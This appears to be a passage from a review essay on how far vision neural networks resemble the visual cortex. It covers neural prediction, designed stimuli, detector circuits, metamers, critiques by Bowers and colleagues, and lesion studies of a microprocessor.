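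Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, reported nearly the same figure for IT. They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques looked at 5,760 pictures of objects from eight categories. The researchers had rotated and resized the objects and placed them on unrelated backgrounds. They also ran the pictures through thousands of small networks, and those that sorted the objects better tended to predict IT responses better. Among networks tuned to sort objects, the correlation between sorting performance and IT prediction was 0.78.

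They then built a larger network that recognised objects about as well as people do. They used no brain recordings to design it, but its top layer explained 48.5 per cent of the explainable variation at the median site in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below the top matched V4 best, explaining 51.7 per cent.

To match IT as well as it did, the network must have captured more about the images than object categories such as car or face. Yamins and colleagues compared it with a hypothetical observer that knew every object's category. This observer predicted IT considerably worse than the network did, and it explained essentially nothing in V4. Researchers dispute how much such scores reveal about the brain.

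Later experiments mostly confirm that deeper layers match later brain areas. *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain* describes the same ordering in human brain scans. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, the layer that best matched V4 was deeper than the one that best matched V1 in most networks. But a network with random weights matched both areas at the same layer, so stacking layers is not enough to produce the ordering.

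### Tuning curves, lesions and preferred stimuli

A tuning curve plots a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a bar. Researchers can draw one for an artificial unit in minutes and without noise. The curve also shows the weaker responses that feature visualisation leaves out.

Interpretability researchers have also borrowed the lesion study. Neurologists have long inferred what a brain region does from what patients can no longer do after it is injured. In a network, a researcher can set a filter's weights to zero, record what changes and then restore the weights. Removing CLIP's location heads, which made the model rely less on the background of a bird photograph, was a lesion experiment of this kind.

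Networks have also helped researchers reinterpret lesion studies in animals. Monkeys without a perirhinal cortex, a region next to IT, had done well on tests of object perception, which seemed to conflict with evidence from human patients. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* used a network as a stand-in for the ventral stream. A simple readout from a layer that matched high-level visual cortex could account for the monkeys' choices. The tests probably didn't require perirhinal cortex, so they were weak evidence about what it does.

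Finding a neuron's preferred stimulus is harder in an animal than in a network. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes a circular problem in which researchers need the best stimulus to find out what an area encodes, but cannot recognise that stimulus until they have tried it. Hubel and Wiesel reportedly discovered their first edge-detecting cell by accident, when the edge of a glass slide cast a moving line on the screen. Feature visualisation solves the problem for an artificial unit because a program can compute the unit's gradient. Nobody can compute a living neuron's gradient, but a network can help in other ways.

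### Images designed to drive real neurons

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo published one solution in 2019. They first fitted a model to each recording site in V4 of three macaques, using the internal activations of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, which uses data of this kind, describes a set of 640 greyscale pictures of objects and at least 31 showings of each image. Because the model is a network, its gradient tells the researcher how to alter an image step by step:

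$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial \hat r_n(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The researchers then showed the finished images to the monkeys. The designed images typically drove a site about 40 per cent above the highest rate that any of the naturalistic pictures had produced. The researchers also tried to activate one site while keeping its neighbours quiet. They partly succeeded, even though the sites responded to overlapping parts of the image.

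Carlos Ponce and colleagues searched for pictures that strongly excite a neuron without using a model of that neuron. They used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* explains that the generator was trained largely to reconstruct photographs from the activations of an object-recognition network, so it can draw a wide variety of shapes, colours and textures. The researchers showed a monkey a batch of generated pictures, kept the lists behind the pictures that made the neuron fire most, and recombined and slightly altered those lists to make the next batch. In 25 of 46 such experiments on sites in IT in six macaques, the evolved pictures drove the site significantly more strongly than the best natural pictures did. Some evolved pictures resembled distorted faces, and others showed shapes that researchers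 probably wouldn't have thought to test.

Edgar Walker and colleagues trained a network on the responses of thousands of neurons in mouse V1, used it to design the most exciting image for each neuron, and showed these images to the same neurons on a later day. Many of these neurons responded most strongly to corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, rather than to the small patch of parallel stripes that textbooks describe as a V1 neuron's preferred stimulus. They also responded significantly more strongly to their designed images than to control images.

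*Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* explains that such experiments provide causal evidence, which comparing responses to the same photographs cannot do. Features tend to occur together in photographs, so a model can predict a neuron's responses well from the wrong feature. If a neuron responds to fur and the model relies on the eyes that usually come with it, the model's predictions will be right for most pictures of animals, but an image full of eyes would expose the mistake.

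The result of a search still depends on which images its generator can produce. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, the researchers therefore ran two searches for the same neuron side by side, with different generators. The images a neuron responds to least can also matter. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports on 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in V4. Many fire at a moderate rate by default, and one visual feature raises that rate while a different one lowers it. Searching only for the most exciting image would miss the feature that lowers the rate.

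### A detector in a network and its counterpart in mice

All these experiments use a network as a tool, and none requires understanding how it works. Researchers who looked inside InceptionV1, which Google published in 2014, found units more directly relevant to neuroscience. Nick Cammarata and colleagues described its curve detectors in 2020. Each detector responds to curves facing a particular direction, and together they cover every direction. Neuroscientists already knew of neurons in V4 that respond to curves.

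*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a less expected family of fifteen units, about a third of the way through the same network. They respond when one side of a small region has a fine pattern and the other a coarse or smooth one, such as where a hummingbird's feathers meet a blurred background. The researchers plotted tuning curves using artificial images, varying the angle of the dividing line and the difference in fineness between the two sides. Each unit preferred a limited range of angles, and together the units covered all 360 degrees.

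The weights show how the units work. The layer before them contains a group of units that respond to fine patterns and another group that responds to coarse ones. A high-low frequency detector takes positive weights from one group on one side and negative weights on the other, and does the reverse with the second group. Somewhat simplified, a detector for "fine on the left" computes

$$s = (H_{\text{left}} - L_{\text{left}}) + (L_{\text{right}} - H_{\text{right}})$$

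where $H$ and $L$ measure fine and coarse patterns. Feathers on the left of a blurred background give $(1-0)+(1-0) = 2$. Feathers everywhere give $(1-0)+(0-1) = 0$, and feathers on the right give −2, which the network sets to zero. In the next layer, many of the units that rely most on these detectors help to find the boundaries of objects, and they mostly ignore which side is the fine one. The researchers found similar units in three other networks, at nearly the same depth.

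Five years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, reported neurons in mouse V1 that look like a counterpart. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons with a microscope, and trained networks overnight to predict the responses. For each neuron, they then designed 20 images that differed as much as possible while keeping the model's predicted response to each at or above 85 per cent of the neuron's strongest response. In the mice, the neurons responded to these images at about 75 per cent of that level. Randomly altered versions of the image that drove a neuron most strongly produced much weaker responses, even though they were closer to that image than the designed ones were.

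The differences between a neuron's 20 images show which changes it tolerates. Many neurons needed a fixed pattern on one side of their part of the visual field, but the other side could contain any piece of a particular texture. The researchers tested this with new images. Those with a fixed side and a textured side produced 86 per cent of the response to the original 20, but images with texture throughout produced only 31 per cent. In about 77 per cent of the neurons, the textured side had the finer pattern.

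Ding and colleagues point out the parallel with high-low frequency detectors and suggest that both help to separate objects from their surroundings. To examine the idea, they took photographs of birds in which people had marked the bird's outline, and replaced the bird and background with striped patterns. They tested these pictures on models of the neurons, not on the mice. For 99.1 per cent of the modelled neurons, the part of the pictures that produced the strongest response contained a boundary.

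The InceptionV1 units suggested a plausible interpretation of the mouse neurons but did not lead to their discovery. Ding and colleagues searched for any change a neuron would tolerate, without assuming what they would find. Still, the mouse visual cortex and a network trained to label photographs both contain units that compare fine and coarse patterns, which is notable because nobody designed the network to have such units.

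The same study also examines Hubel and Wiesel's suggestion that tolerant cells draw on less tolerant ones. It used MICrONS, a data set that combines recordings from a mouse's visual cortex with a microscopic map of its wiring. Neurons that received a connection were more tolerant than the neurons that sent it, by an average of 0.16 on the study's scale, compared with 0.14 for pairs that lay close enough to connect but did not. The difference is small and based on only 19 sending neurons, but it links tolerance to actual connections between individual cells, which Hubel and Wiesel could only infer.

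### Models of V4 neurons small enough to read

Neuroscientists may have a network that predicts a brain area's responses and still not understand either the network or the brain area. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial intelligence versus neuroscience*, point out that "interpretability" means different things in the two fields. A neuroscientist may be content to know which layer corresponds to V4, but that does not explain how the layer or V4 turns an image into a response.

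Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, dealt with this by shrinking the model. They started with a 60-million-parameter network that predicted the responses of macaque V4 neurons very well, then produced models with comparable accuracy and 5,000 times fewer parameters, or about 12,000 each. The detailed figures below come from an earlier version, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2023), and may differ slightly from the final ones.

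A small network trained directly on the recordings learned the noise and explained only 11 per cent of the explainable variation. The researchers therefore used distillation, in which they had the large network predict responses to 12 million photographs and trained a five-layer network on these predictions. Then they removed the filters that contributed least and retrained the rest, until accuracy had fallen by 5 per cent. They did this separately for every neuron.

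| Model of V4 neurons | Explainable variation explained, median neuron | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with a linear map | 45% | About 500 times the parameters of a compact model |
| Large model | 60% | About 150,000 filters |
| Compact model | 55% | About 164 filters |

Cowley and colleagues also tested the compact models on monkeys. Images designed with a model drove the neuron it modelled to about 2.5 times its average response to ordinary photographs. The best match from a bank of 500,000 photographs drove it to about 2.4 times. A photograph can be altered in countless ways and still look much the same to a person, and the researchers used the models to find such alterations that would change a neuron's response. Those meant to raise the response raised it by 84 per cent on average, and those meant to lower it lowered it by 33 per cent.

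The models were small enough for the researchers to compare them filter by filter. The first three layers were similar across the neurons' models. The fourth layer had far fewer filters, and each model combined the shared signals differently there. A single model with ten shared filters in each early layer predicted all the neurons' responses better than ResNet-50 did. V4 neurons may therefore rely on the same circuits in V1 and V2, the areas before V4, and differ only in how they combine the output of those areas.

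They worked out in full how one model neuron responds to small dots. None of its early filters detects dots. When they switched off the third layer's 54 filters one after another, about 40 hardly affected the neuron's preference for a particular size, and about ten produced most of it. Of the six most important filters, four each respond to one curved corner of a dot, and two respond to long edges and inhibit the neuron.

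An example with invented numbers shows how this detects size. Suppose each corner filter adds 1 at the place where the centre of a small dot would be. For a small dot, all four places coincide and the sum is 4. The dot has no long edges, so the inhibition is only 0.5 and the result is 3.5. For a large dot, the four places lie apart, so no place gets more than 1. The long edges cause an inhibition of 2, so the result is at most −1, which the network sets to zero. A tiny dot activates the corner filters too weakly to produce a large sum.

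This explanation describes a mechanism whose parts a neuroscientist can look for in an animal. We don't yet know whether real dot-selective neurons work this way, since different circuits can produce the same responses. Cowley and colleagues present it as a hypothesis to test. They also found that models of V1 and IT can shrink considerably.

### Neurons that respond to a face and a name

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported on eight people with epilepsy who had electrodes deep in their brains so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. One patient had a neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her masked as Catwoman and her written name. Scientists now call such neurons concept cells.

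Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found something similar in CLIP in 2021. Using feature visualisation and the images that activated each unit most, they found a unit that responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". They called such units multimodal neurons and compared them to Quiroga's cells. Units in an ordinary image classifier rarely connect pictures with words in this way. CLIP's training encourages this because a photograph of a spider and a picture of the word are likely to have similar captions in the training data.

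The comparison is limited because concept cells lie in the hippocampus and neighbouring regions, which are important for memory and come after the ventral stream, whereas CLIP's units are part of its image encoder. A concept cell also probably responds to more than one concept. Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a typical cell responds to about 0.54 per cent of the things a person can recognise, which would be 54 to 162 things if the person recognises between 10,000 and 30,000. A patient can look at only about a hundred pictures in a session, so the session can miss most of the things a cell responds to.

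Goh and his colleagues realised that if a unit responds to both an object and its written name, text in an image might override what the image shows. CLIP correctly identified an apple, but when they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it, the model classified it as an iPod with 99.7 per cent confidence. Another unit responded to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, and when they placed dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle, the model classified it as a piggy bank. Joseph and colleagues later tried to defend against these typographic attacks by deleting features.

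Inspecting the units helped the researchers choose which words and symbols to try, and they confirmed the fault with a pen and a piece of paper. Anyone might have found it by photographing a labelled object, but this is still a fairly clear case of inspection leading to a fault that an ordinary accuracy test would have missed.

A patient with a neuron that responds to both pictures of Halle Berry and her written name does not mistake the name for the actress. A shared response therefore need not cause confusion, provided that other neurons encode whether the person is reading or looking at a face. In CLIP, however, a written word can move the image's vector towards the wrong label even if other units encode that it is only writing.

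## How far does the likeness between vision models and brains go?

A network that predicts a neuron's responses may compute them in an entirely different way, as Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. They illustrate this with a borrowed example, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although one works with a circuit and the other with gears. Their article appeared in a journal in 2023 along with replies from other researchers, and much of the dispute is about what a good prediction shows.

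### What a good prediction can hide

Networks often learn shortcuts that people never use, such as relying on a few pixels that give away the answer. Marin Dujmović and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Bowers article, tested whether a network with such a shortcut could still look similar to a brain. They used representational similarity analysis, in which the researcher measures how much the brain's response differs between each pair of images, does the same for the network, and correlates the two lists. This method doesn't fit a weighted sum to each neuron.

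Suppose a network ignores the objects and registers only the horizontal position of a small patch that marks the category. The table uses invented numbers. In the third column, the patch is at position 10 for cats, 12 for dogs and 20 for cars. The last column swaps the positions for dogs and cars.

| Pair of images | Difference in IT | Difference in the network | Difference after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
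| Cat and dog | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Cat and car | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Dog and car | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Correlation with IT | | 0.99 | −0.78 |

The network knows nothing about animals or cars in either case, but the first arrangement makes it look almost exactly like IT.

Dujmović and colleagues found this effect with real recordings from macaques. With the patches in suitable places, the network that relied on them matched IT as well as networks trained on ImageNet and then on the same photographs without patches. According to Bowers and colleagues, the usual method of predicting each neuron's response with a weighted sum is also vulnerable. In then unpublished work, predictions improved drastically when the images contained the patches, wherever the patches were.

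The scores are also based on little data. Brain-Score, a public platform that ranks models by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour, at the time used five studies with three monkeys in total for its IT score. Models ranked quite differently on its two sets of V1 recordings, with a correlation of only 0.42. One network scored 0.783 on the first set, in the top ten, but 0.245 on the second, outside the top 110.

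These criticisms apply less to the experiments with designed images, which would probably have shown if a network relied on the wrong feature. The networks used to design those images must have captured something about what the neurons respond to, though they could still compute it differently than the brain does.

### Where people and networks part

Bowers and colleagues want researchers to test networks with controlled experiments, which change one property of an image at a time. They list many that networks fail:

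- **Texture and shape.** A network saw a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. It classified the picture as an elephant with 63.9 per cent confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. People go by the shape.
- **Local and global shape.** Networks recognised some animals from silhouettes. They coped better when the parts of the silhouette were rearranged than when its outline was jagged, whereas people did the opposite.
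- **Relations between parts.** People who had learned a figure made of lines rarely confused it with a version in which one line had moved from above its neighbour to below. Networks did confuse them, even after training on such relations.
- **Uncrowding.** A square around two short lines makes it harder for people to see which way the upper line is shifted. Adding more squares beside the first makes it easier again, probably because people group the squares together. Standard networks don't show this effect.

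Some of these differences may come from the networks' training data. But in one experiment, researchers took a 50-layer network that had learned to prefer shape and trained only its last layer on new figures. The network still relied on features other than shape.

In their reply, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) accept many of the failures but regard them as limits of networks at one point in time. They point out that networks used to rely on texture, while some newer ones rely on shape about as much as people do, and that some also match or outperform people on distorted images. They see the list of failures as goals for future models and ask why critics single out networks when no other model that works on images passes these tests either.

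Bowers and colleagues prefer other models, including one that explains some aspects of uncrowding. Some of these models cannot take a photograph as input, but they think that should not disqualify a theory. Wichmann and his co-authors think the ability to take any image matters a great deal, because it lets anyone test a model's predictions. Schrimpf, who helped to build Brain-Score, and his co-authors also complain that the critics offer no alternative and avoid public benchmarks.

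This is a fair defence of networks as the best available models for predicting responses to photographs, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they work like the brain, since the best available model can still have the wrong mechanism. Progress has also been uneven. Bowers and colleagues measured how often people and models misclassify the same images, on a scale where 0 means no more often than chance and 1 means always. For pictures reduced to edges, the ten highest-ranked models on Brain-Score reached only 0.17.

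Others would keep the networks but train them differently. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, recommend tasks closer to those vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing movements. Galit Yovel and Naphtali Abudarham suggest training on video from cameras worn on infants' heads. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) value networks as a general framework that researchers can extend to many psychological findings.

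Yaoda Xu and Maryam Vaziri-Pashkam agree with Bowers. In the brain scans they analyzed, representations of objects became increasingly stable in higher visual areas when irrelevant features of the image changed. They did not find this in networks trained to classify objects, whatever the architecture. They also ask what anyone would gain by replacing one black box, the brain, with another.

### Images that only the model recognises

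Each experiment on Bowers's list tests a difference that someone already suspected. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for differences without deciding in advance what they would be. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system cannot tell apart. For example, a screen can mix red and green light into a yellow that looks the same to us as pure yellow light.

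A network has metamers because its layers discard information. If a unit passes on only the sum of two pixels, the pairs (3, 1) and (0, 4) both become 4, and no later layer can recover the difference. People must discard information too, or they could not recognise a dog in a new pose. If the network discards the same information that people do, people should still recognise its metamers.

To make one, the researchers ran a photograph $x$ through the network and saved the activations $a(x)$ of one layer. They then started from an image of random noise, $x'$, and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to reduce

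$$\frac{\|a(x') - a(x)\|}{\|a(x)\|}$$

They kept the weights fixed and accepted the result only if the activations matched closely and the network gave both images the same label. People then sorted the finished images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right one time in 16.

People recognised metamers from early layers, which still resembled the photographs. Their accuracy fell for later layers and was close to chance for the last ones. Many of the images from these last layers looked like noise, although the network classified them as reliably as the originals. All ten standard image classifiers showed the same pattern, including two that held the top places at the time on a benchmark of neural prediction.

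The researchers tried several remedies. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture produced metamers that were about as unrecognisable. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny pixel changes designed to fool it, helped significantly, but people still recognised metamers from the late layers of every network less well than natural images. Across 26 models, the recognisability of a model's metamers was not significantly related to how well the model predicted brain responses.

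Other networks also usually failed to recognise a standard network's late metamers, so these images mostly reflect peculiarities of one network rather than anything object recognition requires. Each person might have similar peculiarities, but nobody can check this in the same way without access to the brain's internal activations. Feather and colleagues doubt that such peculiarities are inevitable, because changes to training and architecture reduced them in networks, but this doesn't show that people lack them.

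A model that fails the test cannot be a complete account of how people recognise objects, though parts of it may still resemble something in the brain. Passing would prove little, since even a model that copied its input unchanged would pass. Its only metamer of a photograph would be the photograph itself.

### More accurate models, less like us?

In 2014, networks that classified objects more accurately also tended to better predict neural responses in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which suggested that engineers would produce better models of the brain by making their networks more accurate. Thomas Fel, Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and a colleague tested this in 2022 with 84 networks trained on ImageNet. They compared the parts of an image that each network relied on with those that people relied on.

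The human data came largely from an online game, in which players painted over the parts of a picture that they thought were most useful for recognising the object. It had produced nearly half a million maps. For the networks, the researchers used gradient heatmaps. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which for $n$ regions is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of region $i$. Suppose people rank four parts of a dog photograph in the order snout, ears, paws, grass. A network that swaps only the last two gets $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. One that puts the grass first and keeps the rest in order gets $1 - 72/60 = -0.2$.

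The more accurate networks tended to agree less with people. In 2023, Linsley and colleagues reported a similar trend for the brain, with networks becoming worse at predicting IT responses as they became more accurate on ImageNet. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, therefore agreed with Bowers about the problem and added that it was getting worse as networks grew, but they disagreed that researchers need to give up on networks.

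Their remedy was to train on the human maps as well as the labels. Somewhat simplified, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_s \| g_s(x) - h_s(x) \|^2$$

where $h_s$ is the human map at resolution $s$, $g_s$ is the network's heatmap at the same resolution, and $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts. The penalty that Ross and colleagues designed only tells a network which regions to avoid, whereas this one also tells it which parts of the object to rely on, and how much. In his thesis, Fel reports that networks trained this way adopted human strategies and, to his surprise, also became more accurate.

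Some increase in agreement is expected when training rewards it. The 2023 experiments are better evidence because the networks trained on human maps also did not show the trade-off between accuracy and predicting IT, even though their training used no recordings from neurons.

Later results on large models are mixed. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report that as networks reach or exceed human accuracy, their match with primate perception and neural responses on three benchmarks is levelling off, and in some cases getting worse. They conclude that vision science should develop its own models based on biology. Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 models under controlled conditions and found that larger ones kept getting closer to human behaviour, while their match with neurons levelled off.

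But Joséphine Raugel and colleagues at Meta reported in 2025 that among versions of one model, DINOv3, larger size and longer training both increased the similarity to human brain recordings. The kind of training images also mattered. The earlier surveys had compared networks that differed in many ways at once, and had used electrodes in monkeys instead of brain scans of people. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't always make a network less like a brain, but it no longer reliably makes it more like one.

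### A chip that nobody needed to decode

Even a network that matched the brain perfectly would help only if neuroscientists could understand it. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagined a neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers damaged with a hammer. She finds that the ones whose displays don't work all have damaged video cards, but she still doesn't know how a computer works.

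In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a real version of this experiment. They simulated all 3,510 main transistors of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, while it started the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves or adds numbers held in small stores called registers. Its adders consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. A good method of analysis should recover at least part of this hierarchy.

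| Method from neuroscience | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" | There is one physical type, used in different circuits |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,560 stopped all three games, 186 only one | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Tuning curves | A few transistors strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel | These transistors do not directly control brightness |
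| Tracing influence between regions from their activity | Some real connections | It missed others and reported a false one |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing | Both signals are real but say little about how the chip computes |

The lesion result is the most instructive. A neuroscientist might reproducibly find that removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong from starting, and wrongly conclude that it is a "Donkey Kong transistor". The transistor really belongs to something like an adder, which the other two games didn't happen to need while starting.

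Jonas and Kording had perfect recordings and a complete wiring diagram of the chip, so more data would not have helped. They think better experiments and theories would have. If the chip had run one operation over and over, disabling transistors would have revealed more, and anyone who suspected it contained adders could have searched for them.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from a chip to a brain. A brain has many kinds of cell, works in parallel and can reorganise itself after an injury. But most of these differences make the brain harder to analyse, so they give little reason to trust a method that fails on the chip.

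The lesson also applies to researchers who study artificial networks with tuning curves and lesions. The work on high-low frequency detectors went further, because researchers also traced the units' weights. Researchers can check an explanation of a chip with its engineers, but for a trained network they have to create a known answer to check against, by planting a trigger or building a unit that follows a known rule.

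### Does a selective unit matter?

Neuroscientists often assume that a neuron with a strong preference is important for whatever it prefers. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind tested the same assumption in image classifiers. They measured a unit's selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for the class it responds to most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all the others. A unit that averages 8 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.6. One that responds only to cats scores 1.

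They then switched off units and recorded how far accuracy fell. Highly selective units were no more important than units that responded to many classes. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost more accuracy than networks that had learned to generalise. A "cat neuron" is easy to describe, but a researcher who studies only such units may miss most of what the network uses.

Bolei Zhou and colleagues objected the same year that damage to single classes barely shows in overall accuracy. If deleting a unit lowers accuracy on one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes by 50 percentage points and leaves the others unchanged, average accuracy falls by only 0.05 points. They found that deleting a selective unit could considerably lower accuracy on particular classes.

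In 2020, Matthew Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity during training instead of deleting units afterwards. In some networks they could reduce it greatly with little or no loss of accuracy, and increasing it made networks perform worse. Selective units can therefore matter for particular classes in a trained network, but a network can classify well without highly selective units. Experiments on networks cannot settle whether the brain needs them.

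### Two meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers disagree partly because they want different things from a model. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson traces much of the controversy to different views of what counts as progress in neuroscience.

In *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial intelligence versus neuroscience*, Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko distinguish two goals. AI researchers usually want to know how a model's parts contribute to its output. Neuroscientists consider a model interpretable if its parts correspond to something in the brain, such as an area or a known phenomenon like feedback from later areas to earlier ones.

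A model can meet one standard without meeting the other. A layer that matches visual area V4 may satisfy a neuroscientist but not a developer. A developer may fully understand how a unit detects a photographer's tag, even though that unit probably has no counterpart in a monkey's brain. Kar and his co-authors conclude that AI and neuroscience can pursue their goals independently, though both can use tools such as feature visualisation and attribution.

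Neuroscience and machine learning may also be moving in opposite directions. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes neuroscientists training large models on brain recordings and judging them by how well they predict, and machine learning researchers searching for circuits inside models built to predict.

### Predictor, explanation or practice material

The evidence that vision networks can predict brain responses is strong but limited. They predict responses to photographs in the visual areas V4 and IT better than earlier models did, and images designed with them drive real neurons. However, this evidence comes from few animals and a narrow range of pictures, and networks that recognize objects better no longer always predict brain responses better.

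The claim that networks explain the brain has much weaker support. The metamers show that standard networks discard information that people need, and the pixel patches show that a network can score highly with the wrong mechanism. A specific circuit is a better candidate for an explanation than a whole network, but the one proposed for dot-selective V4 neurons is still a hypothesis.

Networks are also useful for testing methods of analysis, whether or not they resemble the brain. If a method gives wrong answers about a network, which researchers can record completely and alter at will, they have good reason to distrust it on an animal. Success on a network is weaker evidence that the method will work on a brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that many of neuroscience's methods have to cope with noise and scarce data, which are rarely problems when studying a network, and that artificial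 networks may mix their features together more than brains do. When a method works on a network, researchers therefore still have to show that it also works on neurons, and they have done this for few methods.
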